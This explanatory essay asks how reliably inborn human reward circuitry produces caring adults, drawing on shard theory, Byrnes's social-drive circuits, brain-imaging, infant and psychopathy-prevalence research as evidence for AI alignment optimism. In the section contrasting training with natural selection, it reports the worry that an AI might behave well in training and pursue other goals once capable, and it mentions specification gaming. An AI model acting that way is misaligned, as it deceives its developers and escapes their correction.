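# How reliably human reward circuitry produces prosocial adults

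## The claim and what would count as success

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the ends their developers intend, argue that people become caring adults by learning from simple, inborn rewards. They take this as evidence that crude rewards can reliably produce good values. Newborns feel pain, hunger and the pleasure of sweetness, but have no views about honesty or the welfare of strangers. By the age of twenty, they usually have such views and act on them at least sometimes. Psychologists and philosophers have long argued over how this change happens, and alignment researchers took up the question around 2022.

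Reward circuitry is the set of inborn brain circuits that respond to events such as sweetness, pain or a smile with signals that strengthen or weaken the thoughts and actions that came just before. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on the brain's social drives, describes the brain as having a "reward function" that counts pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, and that covers dozens of other events. Learning from such signals is called reinforcement learning, and engineers train AI systems on the same principle.

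Researchers discovered part of the anatomy of reward by accident. *Shard theory is it true for humans*, a review of the psychology and neuroscience, describes how a researcher named Milner put an electrode in the wrong part of a rat's brain. When rats with electrodes at that spot could switch on the current with a lever, they pressed it to exhaustion and ignored food even when starving. Spots where stimulation had this effect turned out to share a supply of dopamine, a chemical messenger, from neurons in the ventral tegmental area. This small region also supplies parts of the brain involved in emotion, motivation and planning.

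### From juice to friendship

In 2022, Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), built a theory of human values on this machinery and called it shard theory. Their leading example is a baby who happens to get some juice in its mouth from a pouch. The tongue registers sugar, and the ventral tegmental area releases dopamine. Credit assignment, the process that selects which earlier thoughts or actions to strengthen after a reward, then strengthens the thoughts the baby was having a moment before, such as those involved in seeing the pouch and reaching for it. The next time a pouch is in view, the baby is more likely to grab it.

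That takes care of pouches within reach. A formula from reinforcement learning shows how the learning spreads back to searching and planning. Let V stand for the brain's running estimate of the reward still to come, and r for the reward that has just arrived. In the simplest version, the signal that does the strengthening is the prediction error:

δ = r + V(after) − V(before)

At the first sip the baby expected nothing, so a reward of 1 gives an error of 1. After many sips, seeing the pouch raises the estimate from 0 to 1, so the error now occurs at that earlier moment (0 + 1 − 0 = 1). The baby now expects the sip, so the sip produces no error (1 + 0 − 1 = 0). From then on, the thoughts that brought the pouch into view grow stronger: turning round, crawling to the kitchen, remembering where the pouch was yesterday. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* notes that the responses of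 some dopamine neurons closely parallel prediction errors, which gives the formula some support.

The child in this story learns to want juice, not dopamine, even though dopamine drove the learning. This is because credit assignment can only strengthen thoughts the child is having, and a one-year-old thinks about pouches and kitchens. Pope and Turner call the result a shard, a learned influence on decisions that is active mainly in situations like those in which it led to reward. Milner's rats show what can happen when an action triggers the reward signal directly, without anything like juice to cause it.

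CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives an example with a friend in place of the juice. A person sees a friend smile, the reward circuitry responds, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After years of this, the person has a lasting inclination to seek the friend out and please them. If the juice story is right about what people come to want, the person's desire is for the friend and not the pleasant signal. That could amount to intrinsic concern, which means caring about another's welfare for its own sake and not for reward, reputation or fear of punishment. Intrinsic concern is a stronger condition than being prosocial, which means tending to help others or avoid harming them, whatever the motive. The least certain step is the one from smiles to welfare, because a child rewarded by smiling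 faces might just as well come to want company or popularity. Much therefore depends on which social events the circuits respond to.

In a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, Pope described the theory's assumptions about the brain. The genome sets the layout of the cortex, the part of the brain that does most of the deciding, but that layout contains little information about behaviour, so people have to learn their values. Most learning is predicting what the senses will detect next. Reinforcement steers it with comparatively small corrections throughout life.

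None of this is settled. *Shard theory is it true for humans* argues that people probably take most of the concepts in their long-term plans from what others tell or show them, which leaves less for direct reward to explain. Deliberate thought can also override a conditioned want. And a dog given a child's experiences would still end up with a dog's values, so inborn structure must matter more than a theory centred on experience suggests. Byrnes, who accepts much of the picture, adds in *Social drives 1* that the brain promptly unlearns a learned desire once it stops predicting reward. On that view, people would stop wanting juice if it stopped tasting sweet, and concern for others lasts into adulthood only if the circuitry keeps rewarding it.

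### How strong a claim

Pope and Turner claim only that people care for each other "at least some of the time". This is a claim about what is possible, so one loving parent would be enough to establish it.

Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, went further in 2023 in their essay *AI is easy to control*, which argues that the risk of human extinction from AI is about 1%. Byrnes (2023) quotes the relevant passage in full in a reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Pope and Belrose observe that adults cannot directly adjust a child's brain and have to rely on role models, rewards and punishments. They find it striking how well such crude tools work, since most people take on the values of their culture and most are "reasonably pro-social". But they add that lots of people are selfish and antisocial "when they can get away with it", and that children often do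 the opposite of what their parents tell them, just to rebel. They call the human method unreliable, and are optimistic about AI because they think developers have much better access to a neural network than parents have to a child's brain.

An unhedged version of the claim comes from the pseudonymous writer Noosphere89, who in *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment* called the way the reward system imprints values "ridiculously reliable" because almost every human being has empathy for friends and acquaintances, parental instincts and a desire for revenge. Noosphere89 has since disowned that draft of the post, but its version of the claim is still useful because evidence could refute it. Revenge is an odd item on a list of good values, which suggests that Noosphere89 was impressed more by how uniform people are than by how good they are.

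Alignment researchers care about this question because an older comparison, between AI training and natural selection, leads to a more pessimistic conclusion. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Noosphere89 quotes, treats natural selection as a training process with a single objective, the spread of genes, and notes that the creatures it produced invented condoms. By analogy, an AI might behave well in training and pursue something else once it became capable enough. Pope answers that selection shaped only the genome, and that each person's values then formed within one lifetime from that person's own rewards. People who grow up with ice cream and like it have learned exactly what their taste buds rewarded. On this argument, the relevant comparison is between reward circuitry and the adult it helps to produce, where a simple objective seems to have yielded good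 values in most cases. Pope told AXRP that the best way to align an AI is to copy the process behind human values as closely as possible. It remains an open question whether AI training is similar enough to that process for this to work.

### The drives or the parents

Byrnes says that Pope and Belrose mix two stories together. In Story 1, people have inborn drives that make them want, at least to some extent, to be prosocial, fit into their culture and imitate role models. In Story 2, parents and society gradually shape children into kind and productive adults by rewarding and punishing them and controlling what they experience. Byrnes leans towards Story 1. To him, saying that adults make children kind sounds almost as absurd as saying that they give children four-chambered hearts. He makes exceptions for malnutrition, lead dust and isolation from all human contact, any of which can ruin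 a child.

His reasons are in an earlier post, *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*. Genes predict adult personality to a significant degree, and upbringing has little lasting effect on it outside cases of flagrant abuse or neglect. This is consistent with people learning their values from rewards, because most of the rewards come from their own brains rather than from their parents. A parent may praise a child a few times a day, often for the wrong thing, and the child may not even enjoy the praise. A child who finds defiance rewarding in itself might get that reward 3,000 times a day, each time at the moment of the defiant thought. The learning also continues into adulthood. As people move house, change jobs and fall in love, they try other ways of living until they find the ones that suit their inborn rewards.

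The 3,000 figure is illustrative, not measured. The argument also explains temperament better than it explains moral opinions. One of Byrnes's examples of lifelong learning is the swing in American opinion on gay marriage, which happened far too fast for genetic change to have caused it. An inborn wish to fit in could explain why people changed their views along with their neighbours, but not why opinion moved in the direction it did. Story 1 may therefore be right about the readiness to care and conform, while something like Story 2, with society playing a larger part than parents, may be right about what people conform to.

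If Story 1 is mostly right, a particular set of drives is responsible for prosocial adults. Byrnes guesses that the part concerned with compassion and the like would fill hundreds of lines of pseudocode (a program sketched in ordinary words), and says that nobody knows what those lines are. Pope and Belrose stress that the drives are simple, but this doesn't move Byrnes, because their simplicity is no help to someone who doesn't know what they are. If Story 2 is mostly right, the apparent reliability of reward circuitry is really the reliability of families, schools and courts, and we should expect it to drop where those break down.

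### Reliable at what?

A process is reliable if it usually hits its target, and nobody can say what the target of human reward circuitry is. Some critics think this defeats the whole argument. They point out that the main evidence of what the circuitry is for is how people turn out, so anyone who infers the target from human behaviour will find that the behaviour matches it. Empathy is common and good, so it counts as a hit. Psychopathy (a cluster of personality traits including callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and poor self-restraint) is bad but uncommon, so it counts as a rare miss. Boundless compassion is rare too, but its rarity doesn't count as a miss because nobody expected it to be common. Selfishness is both bad and common, but it is accepted as human nature and not counted as a miss. It is hard to think of a population that would have failed this test, because a society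 in which ruinous conduct was the rule would have collapsed before anyone could study it, and people tend to stop minding whatever common conduct remains.

An observer cannot work out what an agent finds rewarding from its actions alone. The observer also needs to know how the agent forms its beliefs, because different combinations of the two can lead to the same action. For example, a man who walks past a beggar may not care about him, or may believe that giving him money would harm the beggar.

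It is better to judge success by an outside standard than by the reward circuitry's own target. Neuroscientists can add to the behavioural evidence by studying what the circuits respond to, but the resulting list of triggers does not settle which values an adult ought to have. Researchers can instead state in advance what counts as a good outcome, then measure how many people reach it. This is closer to what a developer needs, because someone who wants a kind AI has little reason to care whether it matches some purpose hidden in its reward signal. The answer then depends on the standard chosen, so a failure rate, the share of people who fall short, is meaningful only once that standard is stated.

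Four standards cover most of what the two sides have in mind. The least demanding is concern for people close by, which a woman meets when she takes unpaid leave to nurse her brother. Another is absorbing the norms of one's culture. A boy who grows up among people who repay their debts meets this standard if, as a man, he is ashamed to owe a neighbour money. So does a slaveholder's son who learns to believe that slavery is right. Pope and Belrose mean this second standard when they say that people take on their culture's values, while Noosphere89's reference to friends and family falls under the first.

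A harder standard is decent conduct under temptation, orders or power. A cashier meets it if she leaves a hundred pounds in the till when she could take it with no chance of being caught. Cases like hers are the best evidence of motive, because in ordinary life reputation and fear of punishment would explain much of the same good behaviour. They are also scarce, since people who intend to misbehave avoid leaving records. The last standard is concern for outsiders, which a man shows when he gives to famine relief for people in a country he will never visit, who can do nothing for him in return.

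The same person can do very well on one standard and very badly on another. The slaveholder's son may be a devoted father whom people in his county consider a model citizen, and his contempt for the people he owns is part of what he learned so well. It therefore makes no sense to average the four standards into a single score.

### Two ways to fail

When someone does fall short, it matters whether the reward circuitry or the learning went wrong. In a reward design failure, bad values arise because the circuitry is unusual or badly specified, as in a child whose circuits never made another child's crying unpleasant. In a learning failure, bad values arise even though the circuitry is the usual one, as they might in a child whose family laughs and applauds whenever he torments a despised neighbour. AI researchers make a roughly similar distinction between specification gaming, where a system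 exploits a flaw in its reward, and goal misgeneralization, where the reward is sound but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* discusses both.

Failures of learning damage the claim more than failures caused by unusual circuitry. If nearly all callous adults had unusual circuitry, Pope and Belrose could say that the learning works whenever the rewards are right, and a developer's job would be to get the rewards right. That defense is harder to make for learning failures, because the same rewards that produced decent people in one setting have produced cruel people in another.

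Sorting real people into the two groups is difficult. Byrnes holds that inborn reward functions differ from person to person and that the differences are heritable, but a heritable trait doesn't have to come from a difference in reward circuitry. A commenter on his post gave the example of someone whose genes make them small and weak. That person has good reason to fear strong, aggressive people, and may learn to be anxious with the same reward circuitry as everyone else. The anxiety would still show up as heritable in a twin study.

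## What human reward circuits respond to

Judging whether someone's reward circuitry is unusual requires knowing what the usual circuitry rewards. This is fairly easy to work out for sugar and pain, because nerve endings in the tongue and skin detect them. It is harder for kindness, because no nerve ending detects a friend's happiness, and the genes that build the circuitry cannot contain a description of the friend.

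### How genes could reward caring about people

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts out more or less blank and builds concepts from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows genetically specified rules and issues the rewards. The learning subsystem stores everything a person knows about other people as unlabelled patterns, which the steering subsystem cannot interpret. Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague they admire. The shame comes largely from the steering subsystem, which has no concept of a colleague or of admiration. Cognitive scientists call this the symbol grounding problem.

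Byrnes offers a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint that grew out of a 2024 post. The superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem, detects simple patterns of blobs and movement, and neighbouring areas detect simple patterns in sound. Together, these crude detectors react to faces, voices, eye contact and the way people walk. They make mistakes, just as an inborn spider detector would also react to a centipede. When a detector fires, it switches on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species).

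Other circuits then learn which thoughts tend to come just before the flag switches on. They predict the flag, compare the prediction with what the steering subsystem actually did, and correct the error. After enough exposure to faces and voices, just thinking of an absent friend switches the flag on. Involuntary attention keeps these associations accurate. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, a reflex pulls their attention to the spider, so the jitters become associated with spiders rather than with Swift.

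The hardest step is detecting what the other person feels. Normally a person's concept of stress is active when their own body is stressed, and one of the predicting circuits learns that link. Byrnes suggests that the flag interrupts attention to one's own body for a fraction of a second, so any feeling that comes to mind in that moment belongs, or seems to belong, to the other person. If Zoe looks tense, a circuit trained only on the observer's own stress then signals Zoe's stress. The steering subsystem can use that signal because stress, pain and pleasure are among the few things it has built-in responses to. It has no built-in response to saxophones, so it could not use the fact that Zoe is looking at one. On this account, the brain doesn't need a separate detector for smiles, because the observer can learn what smiles mean and the circuit responds to the pleasure behind them.

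### One circuit, four rewards

Whether Zoe's pleasure feels good to the observer depends on a setting that Byrnes calls the "friend (+) vs enemy (–)" parameter. How strongly it feels good or bad depends on arousal, a brief jump in alertness that tracks how much seems to be at stake. A simplified version of the circuit is a product of three numbers:

reward ≈ a × f × p

Here p is how pleased (positive) or displeased (negative) the other person seems, f is the friend or enemy setting, and a is arousal. Suppose a friend is in pain, with a = 1, f = 1 and p = −1. The reward is −1, which is unpleasant and gives the observer a reason to help. If the person in pain is an enemy, f is −1 and the reward becomes +1, so the mechanism that produced compassion now produces pleasure. Arousal would be higher with a boss than with a neighbour because more is at stake, so the boss's moods would matter more.

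*Social drives 1* sorts the circuit's output into four rewards, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about the observer.

| | The other person is not thinking about the observer | The other person is thinking about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: wanting friends to be happy and not to suffer | Approval: wanting friends to like and admire one |
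| Enemy | Schadenfreude: wanting enemies to suffer and not be happy | Provocation: wanting to pick fights with enemies |

According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the same circuit that produces sympathy can also produce the desire for approval. Its detectors respond strongly when someone makes eye contact with the observer, turns to face them or says hello, and that person is nearly always thinking about the observer at the time. The circuit therefore rewards the observer for pleasing people who are paying attention to them, and the observer learns to want to be liked. On this account, someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly notices a voice across the room would grow up caring more about admiration than about other people's welfare.

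Byrnes thinks approval has an enormous influence on ordinary conduct. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, he guesses that it triggers reward thousands of times a day, often when the person is alone and only imagining what friends would think. He argues that someone saving up for a car keeps saving more because it makes them proud today than because of the distant car. He gives the same explanation for why people follow rules when nobody is watching. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history, and so helped to pass on norms.

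But approval has no moral content of its own. It would make people honest or cruel depending on what the people they admire value. This would help explain why people are so good at absorbing the norms of their culture.

Sympathy can also lead people to ignore suffering. If a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, a person can get relief by helping, but thinking about something else is usually easier. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep thinking about the suffering. Part of his explanation is again approval, since people enjoy picturing themselves as compassionate people whom others would admire.

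A minor disagreement may be enough to make someone seem more like an enemy. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, a reader doubted that a wish for approval could explain why people first began to punish rule-breakers. Byrnes replied with an example of two sisters whose parents are choosing one takeaway for the whole family. Alice wants pizza and Beth argues for sushi, which makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain moves Beth some way towards "enemy", and anger and punishment follow. Onlookers learn that anger reveals what a person values, so someone who wants to impress an honest friend now has a reason to be angry with liars. In this account, the motive for punishing liars comes partly from hostility, even though the punishment may protect everyone.

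Half of the reactions in that table are hostile, so how kind the circuit makes people depends on how often they see others as friends. Byrnes attributes that mostly to other circuits, which he doesn't specify. He suggests that one of them makes people more inclined to see someone as a friend if good things happen when that person is around, such as getting food from them when hungry. A rule like that would favour family and neighbours over strangers.

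### How much of this anyone has found

Byrnes calls the detectors and the predicting circuits "rock-solid", and the compassion and spite circuit "much more new and speculative". As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons for friend and enemy. He expects two small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, as the neurons for hunger and fullness do. This would make the switch more abrupt than a simple product implies. His views are still changing. In June 2026 he added a note to an older post, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, saying that little of it was still worth reading.

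The idea is difficult to test in people. According to an interview published by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, the hypothalamus is too small to image readily with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from rodents. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified hypothalamic neurons that make isolation unpleasant for mice and drive them to seek company, as described in Asterisk. The value of company isn't fixed. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, a review, discusses how an isolated animal might go from finding others attractive to finding them aversive as isolation continues.

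A 2014 experiment that Byrnes cites found that rats will free a trapped rat, but only one they feel friendly towards. This fits the friendly half of the circuit he proposes, though he concedes that there may be a simpler explanation, such as rats finding another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. He found no evidence on whether rats make flexible plans to hurt rats they hate.

In a 2023 study reported in Asterisk, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. If many of those types have separate jobs, evolution built a lot of detail into the part of the brain that issues rewards. Each detector may be crude, but a large collection of them, wired together in a particular way, is more complex than the reward optimists have in mind.

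### Does empathy need its own circuit?

Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and AI, argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally in any brain that learns as mammals' brains do. No brain can try every possible situation, so it has to estimate how rewarding a new one will be from similar past situations. To represent the world efficiently, it also uses many of the same neurons for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain". An estimate learned from one's own pain should therefore carry over to hers. Evolution could later strengthen this effect or suppress it towards rivals, but the effect did not have to evolve separately. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* similarly argues that we empathize by default with anything we model as similar to ourselves.

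Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* by comparing tofu with feta. They look alike, so a child who loves tofu may expect to like feta until the first bite. After that, the child judges each by its own taste. Watching someone else eat tofu is likewise different from eating it, because the watcher tastes nothing and stays hungry.

Under the prediction error formula, this kind of spillover would disappear long before adulthood unless something kept rewarding it. If the sight of Ahmed eating raises the watcher's estimate of coming reward to 0.5 and no reward arrives, the error is −0.5. If the brain corrects half of each error, the estimate falls to 0.25 after one such meal and below 0.02 after five.

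Adults still wince when they see a stranger punched in the stomach. Byrnes argues that tensing one's stomach for no reason does so little harm that the brain barely corrects it. That is plausible for a wince, but much less so for giving up a weekend to help someone move house. Millidge has suggested that the brain might turn the spillover into real reward or punishment depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. This would stop the brain from unlearning it, but it is also a dedicated mechanism. The two partly agree, since Byrnes also thinks that thoughts about oneself and others overlap, and he builds his own circuit on that overlap. Byrnes has the better argument where they still disagree, because spillover alone does not explain why concern lasts.

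A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed another explanation that doesn't require a special circuit, which is that people might learn to be nice because it gets a good response almost everywhere. Byrnes points out that he didn't drive as a child because it was forbidden and dangerous, but started without hesitation once he was old enough. If people were kind only because it benefited them, they should give up kindness just as easily when it no longer did. Intrinsic concern needs a more durable basis, and an inborn social reward is one candidate.

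### Charity, revenge and envy in the scanner

The striatum receives much of the brain's dopamine and is large enough to scan, so researchers have looked there for signs that people find social events rewarding. In *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart (2007) gave 19 women $100 each and scanned them with fMRI while some of the money went to a food bank. Some transfers were compulsory, like a tax, and the women could refuse others. Parts of the striatum that responded when a woman received money also responded when the food bank did, even when the transfer was compulsory. The response was stronger when she had a choice, and women whose brains responded more to the food bank's gains than to their own gave more. The response to compulsory transfers is the most informative result because the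 women could not take credit for those transfers.

Punishing a cheat produces a similar response. In *The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment*, Dominique de Quervain and colleagues (2004) had about fifteen men play a game in which a player could send money to a partner. The experimenters quadrupled the sum, and the partner could return half of the total or keep everything. Players whose partner kept it all could then cut the partner's earnings. Part of the striatum was more active when the punishment took money from the cheat than when it was only symbolic. The men with the strongest activity when punishing was free were also willing to pay more to punish when it cost them money. Such punishment can protect future partners, so it may be prosocial even when the punisher enjoys the revenge.

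Human reward circuits can also respond to the misfortune of someone who has done nothing wrong. In *When Your Gain Is My Pain and Your Pain Is My Gain*, Hidehiko Takahashi and colleagues (2009) asked 19 people to imagine themselves in stories with more successful rivals. Envy was associated with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which also responds to pain. When the envied rival then met with misfortune, the striatum responded, more strongly in people who had shown a stronger envy response.

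These studies found reward-like responses to both kindness and spite, which fits Byrnes's table but cannot establish it. The striatum is also active when people are surprised, learning or preparing to move. If it were active in 80% of rewarding tasks and 40% of other tasks, and the two kinds of task were equally common, only two-thirds of the tasks that activated it would be rewarding (0.8 ÷ 1.2). The evidence is stronger than this because the researchers also compared activity with people's choices, but such correlations are imprecise in samples of 19 people or fewer.

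A scan also can't show that a reward is inborn. The striatum responds to money, which people learn to want. The women in Harbaugh's study may have learned to enjoy feeding the hungry in the same way, or they may have enjoyed thinking of themselves as generous. Popular accounts sometimes leave out the limits of scans. Radtke (2025), in *Are we wired for kindness?*, an animation for the education site BrainFacts, says that a decision to donate makes the hypothalamus release oxytocin, a hormone that produces feelings of connectedness. But fMRI has trouble detecting activity in the hypothalamus.

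### What babies prefer

Babies have had less time to learn, so they might show what people start with. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that struggled to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the babies were then offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Many people took this as a sign that humans are born with the beginnings of a moral sense.

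Other laboratories have had trouble repeating the result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animated videos and took detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. The ManyBabies consortium then ran a much larger test, reported in *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*. Its 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and analysed data from 567, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. In the social version, 49.34% preferred the helper, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the characters were pushing a lifeless object, 55.85% preferred the one that pushed it up. If the original rate of 26 in 28 held for babies in general, the preference would almost certainly have shown up in a study this large.

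Hamlin and her collaborators still think that infants prefer helpers. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed 24 babies a video of a toy bear that kept losing its ball. One rabbit always gave the ball back and another always ran off with it. Afterwards 22 of the babies looked longer at the helpful rabbit, for an average of 10.1 seconds against 6.6 for the other. But the preference was fragile. In a second experiment, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then acted out of character once, and only 27 of 48 babies looked longer at the more helpful rabbit. When the uncharacteristic act came first, the babies showed no sign of a preference.

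Woo and colleagues note that pooled analyses find a preference for helpers even when they include the failed replications. Pooled analyses can mislead, however, if laboratories are slower to publish failures, and ManyBabies avoided that problem by committing to its method in advance. The hill scenario may be a poor test and the ball scenario a better one. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of a decade of ManyBabies projects, warns that current methods have limits that larger samples cannot fix. For now, the 2007 study is weak support for any claim about inborn morality.

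Even solid evidence that babies prefer helpers would not show that babies are kind. A selfish baby would also benefit from staying close to whoever helps, and by six months a baby could have learned this from being fed and carried. Babies may also be learning who cares about whom, as the title of *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* suggests, which is useful to know whether or not they are kind.

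### Hitting comes early

Once children are old enough to interact, they often hit each other. In *Physical aggression during early childhood* (2004), the psychologist Richard Tremblay and colleagues asked the mothers of 572 children how often their children hit, bit, kicked and started fights between the ages of 17 and 42 months. About 28% of the children did little or none of this. The rest did it more as they grew, including about 14% of the sample who were highly aggressive throughout. Together with studies of older children, Tremblay's work puts the peak of physical aggression between the ages of two and four, after which most children hit less and less.

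Most children are at their most violent before they start school, which counts against the idea that they start out gentle and learn violence from films or bad company. Violent toddlers are mostly trying to get a toy. They do little damage and may not understand how much a bite hurts.

Optimists need to explain the decline in hitting, which fits either of Byrnes's two stories. Children may stop hitting because parents and teachers punish it, or because they learn to talk, gain self-control and begin to care what their friends think, all of which could happen under very different kinds of parenting. A small minority keep hitting often well into their school years, and some of them become the callous adults whom psychopathy researchers study.

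## How common psychopathy is

The least demanding of the four standards is concern for people close by, and an adult who feels little for anyone, even family, doesn't meet it. Psychopathy is the best-studied form of this failure, so its prevalence gives a first estimate of how often people grow up without concern for others. Published estimates for the general population range from 0% to 21%. Much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers measure psychopathy and whom they test.

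### Checklists and questionnaires

In the 1940s the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described people who felt no remorse or shame and could not love anyone, yet came across as charming and sane. He thought some of them would never commit a crime. Robert Hare, a Canadian psychologist, later drew on Cleckley's description to develop the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which most researchers now treat as the standard test. An assessor interviews the person, reads their case files and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 40. The usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30.

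Most of the items fall into four groups, which *Validating a Four-Factor Model of Psychopathic Personality from the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure* describes as interpersonal (grandiose, deceitful and manipulative), affective (little empathy or remorse), lifestyle (impulsive, parasitic and erratic) and antisocial (easily frustrated and contemptuous of social norms). Only the four affective items, worth 8 of the 40 points, bear directly on concern for others. A man with the maximum score on the interpersonal and affective items but an orderly life and a clean record would score about 16, far below the cut-off. The share of people who lack concern for others could therefore be higher than the share who count as psychopaths.

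Hare developed the checklist with prisoners, and it gives more weight to crime than Cleckley did. One item covers juvenile delinquency and another covers the variety of crimes a person has committed. Someone who has never broken the law scores zero on both and would need 30 of the remaining 36 points to reach the cutoff for psychopathy.

The full checklist also takes a long time and requires files that most people don't have. Surveys of the public often use a 12-item screening version instead, scored out of 24. In prisons, researchers usually count 18 or more as psychopathy and 13 or more as a milder, "subclinical" form.

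Other researchers use self-report questionnaires. *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype-based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits* describes one, the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure, in which people rate 58 statements about themselves from false to true. Their answers produce separate scores for boldness (social dominance, fearlessness and calm under stress), meanness (callous aggression) and disinhibition (poor self-restraint). Boldness is not obviously a defect, since a good firefighter might score highly on it.

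Interviews and questionnaires pick out partly different people. *Investigating the Validity Evidence of the Swedish TriPM in High Security Prisoners* reviews two earlier studies of offenders, in which self-rated meanness correlated with the total score on one of Hare's checklists at 0.35 and 0.27. Even at 0.35, differences on one test account for only about 12% of the differences on the other (0.35² ≈ 0.12).

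### What the surveys found

Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, pooled 15 studies containing 16 samples and 11,497 people. They estimated that 4.5% of adults have psychopathy, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 7.9%. The pooled rate was 1.2% (0% to 3.7%) in studies that used Hare's checklist or one of its versions, and 5.4% in those that used other measures.

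The 4.5% figure does not represent the general public well. Seven of the 16 samples were of university students, whose pooled rate was 8.1%, and three came from particular organisations, where the rate was even higher. In the six community samples, the rate was 1.9%. Students are young, and psychopathic traits tend to decline with age, which may explain part of the gap. The choice of test may also explain some of it, but 16 samples are too few to separate the two effects confidently.

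*Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population of Great Britain* (Coid, Yang and colleagues, 2009) had a better sample. It used the screening version with 638 people aged 16 to 74 and estimated a rate of 0.6%, with an interval of 0.2% to 1.6%. The estimate is imprecise because 0.6% of that sample is only about four people. A household survey also misses prisoners, among whom psychopathy is far more common, but including them would hardly change the result because they make up well under 1% of the British population. In the North American samples that Hare used to set norms for his checklist, 15.7% of male prisoners and 10.3% of female prisoners scored 30 or more.

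*Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the rate of psychopathy depends on the definition by applying six definitions to the same 682 adults' answers to a general personality questionnaire. A trait counted as present if the person's score was at least one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) from the average in the relevant direction. Five of the definitions required roughly 75% of the listed traits for full psychopathy, and the sixth, from the American psychiatric manual, had its own rule. Rates ranged from 0% to 1.0%, with an average of 0.55%.

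For subclinical psychopathy, the requirement dropped to about 60% of the traits, and rates ranged from 0.3% to 4.2%. The biggest increase came with the definition based on boldness, meanness and disinhibition. When it required seven of nine traits, 0.6% of the sample qualified, and lowering the requirement to five added a further 4.2% of the same sample.

The British estimate depends just as much on the cut-off score. Coid and Yang's team set it at 13, a level that prison researchers would call subclinical. According to Sanz-García and colleagues, only 0.1% of the British sample met the stricter cut-off of 18.

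The Spanish study has its own sampling problem, because psychology students recruited the participants from among their friends and relatives. A callous and unreliable person may be less likely to be invited, or to agree to take part as a favour. Twelve of the 15 studies in the 2021 review have a similar problem, because they also relied on people who happened to be available. The low figures are still more believable than the high ones, because several of the studies with high rates used unvalidated cut-offs.

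### Where to draw the line

These disputes matter more because the evidence suggests that psychopaths, unlike people with a broken leg, don't form a distinct group, so there may be no true number of them for a better test to find. In *Prevalence and Correlates of Psychopathy in the General Population*, Berluti, Ploe and colleagues (2025) gave the 58-statement questionnaire to 289 people recruited to mirror the adult population of the United States. Their scores followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, with most people near the middle and progressively fewer towards either end.

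That result alone is weak evidence. Adding up answers to dozens of statements tends to produce a bell curve anyway. And if 1% of Americans were a separate type, a sample of 289 would contain about three of them, too few to make a visible bump in the curve. Results from larger studies, which used statistical methods designed to detect separate types, also generally favour a continuum, according to the 2021 review.

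On a normal curve, the prevalence follows directly from the cut-off. If z is the number of standard deviations between the average and the cut-off, and Φ(z) is the share of people who score below it, then:

rate = 1 − Φ(z)

The table shows where the cut-off would have to be on a single normal curve to produce some of the published figures.

| Cut-off, in standard deviations above average | Share of people above it | Published figure it matches |
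|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 4.5% | Pooled estimate, all tests |
| 2.26 | 1.2% | Pooled estimate, Hare's checklists |
| 2.51 | 0.6% | British households, cut-off of 13 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | British households, cut-off of 18 |

Lowering the cutoff for psychopathy from 2.26 to 1.70 standard deviations above the mean raises the rate from 1.2% to 4.5%. On an IQ scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, this would be like lowering the threshold for giftedness from about 134 to 125. This modest difference in strictness would be enough to produce the whole gap between the published figures, though they also differ because they come from different tests given to different people.

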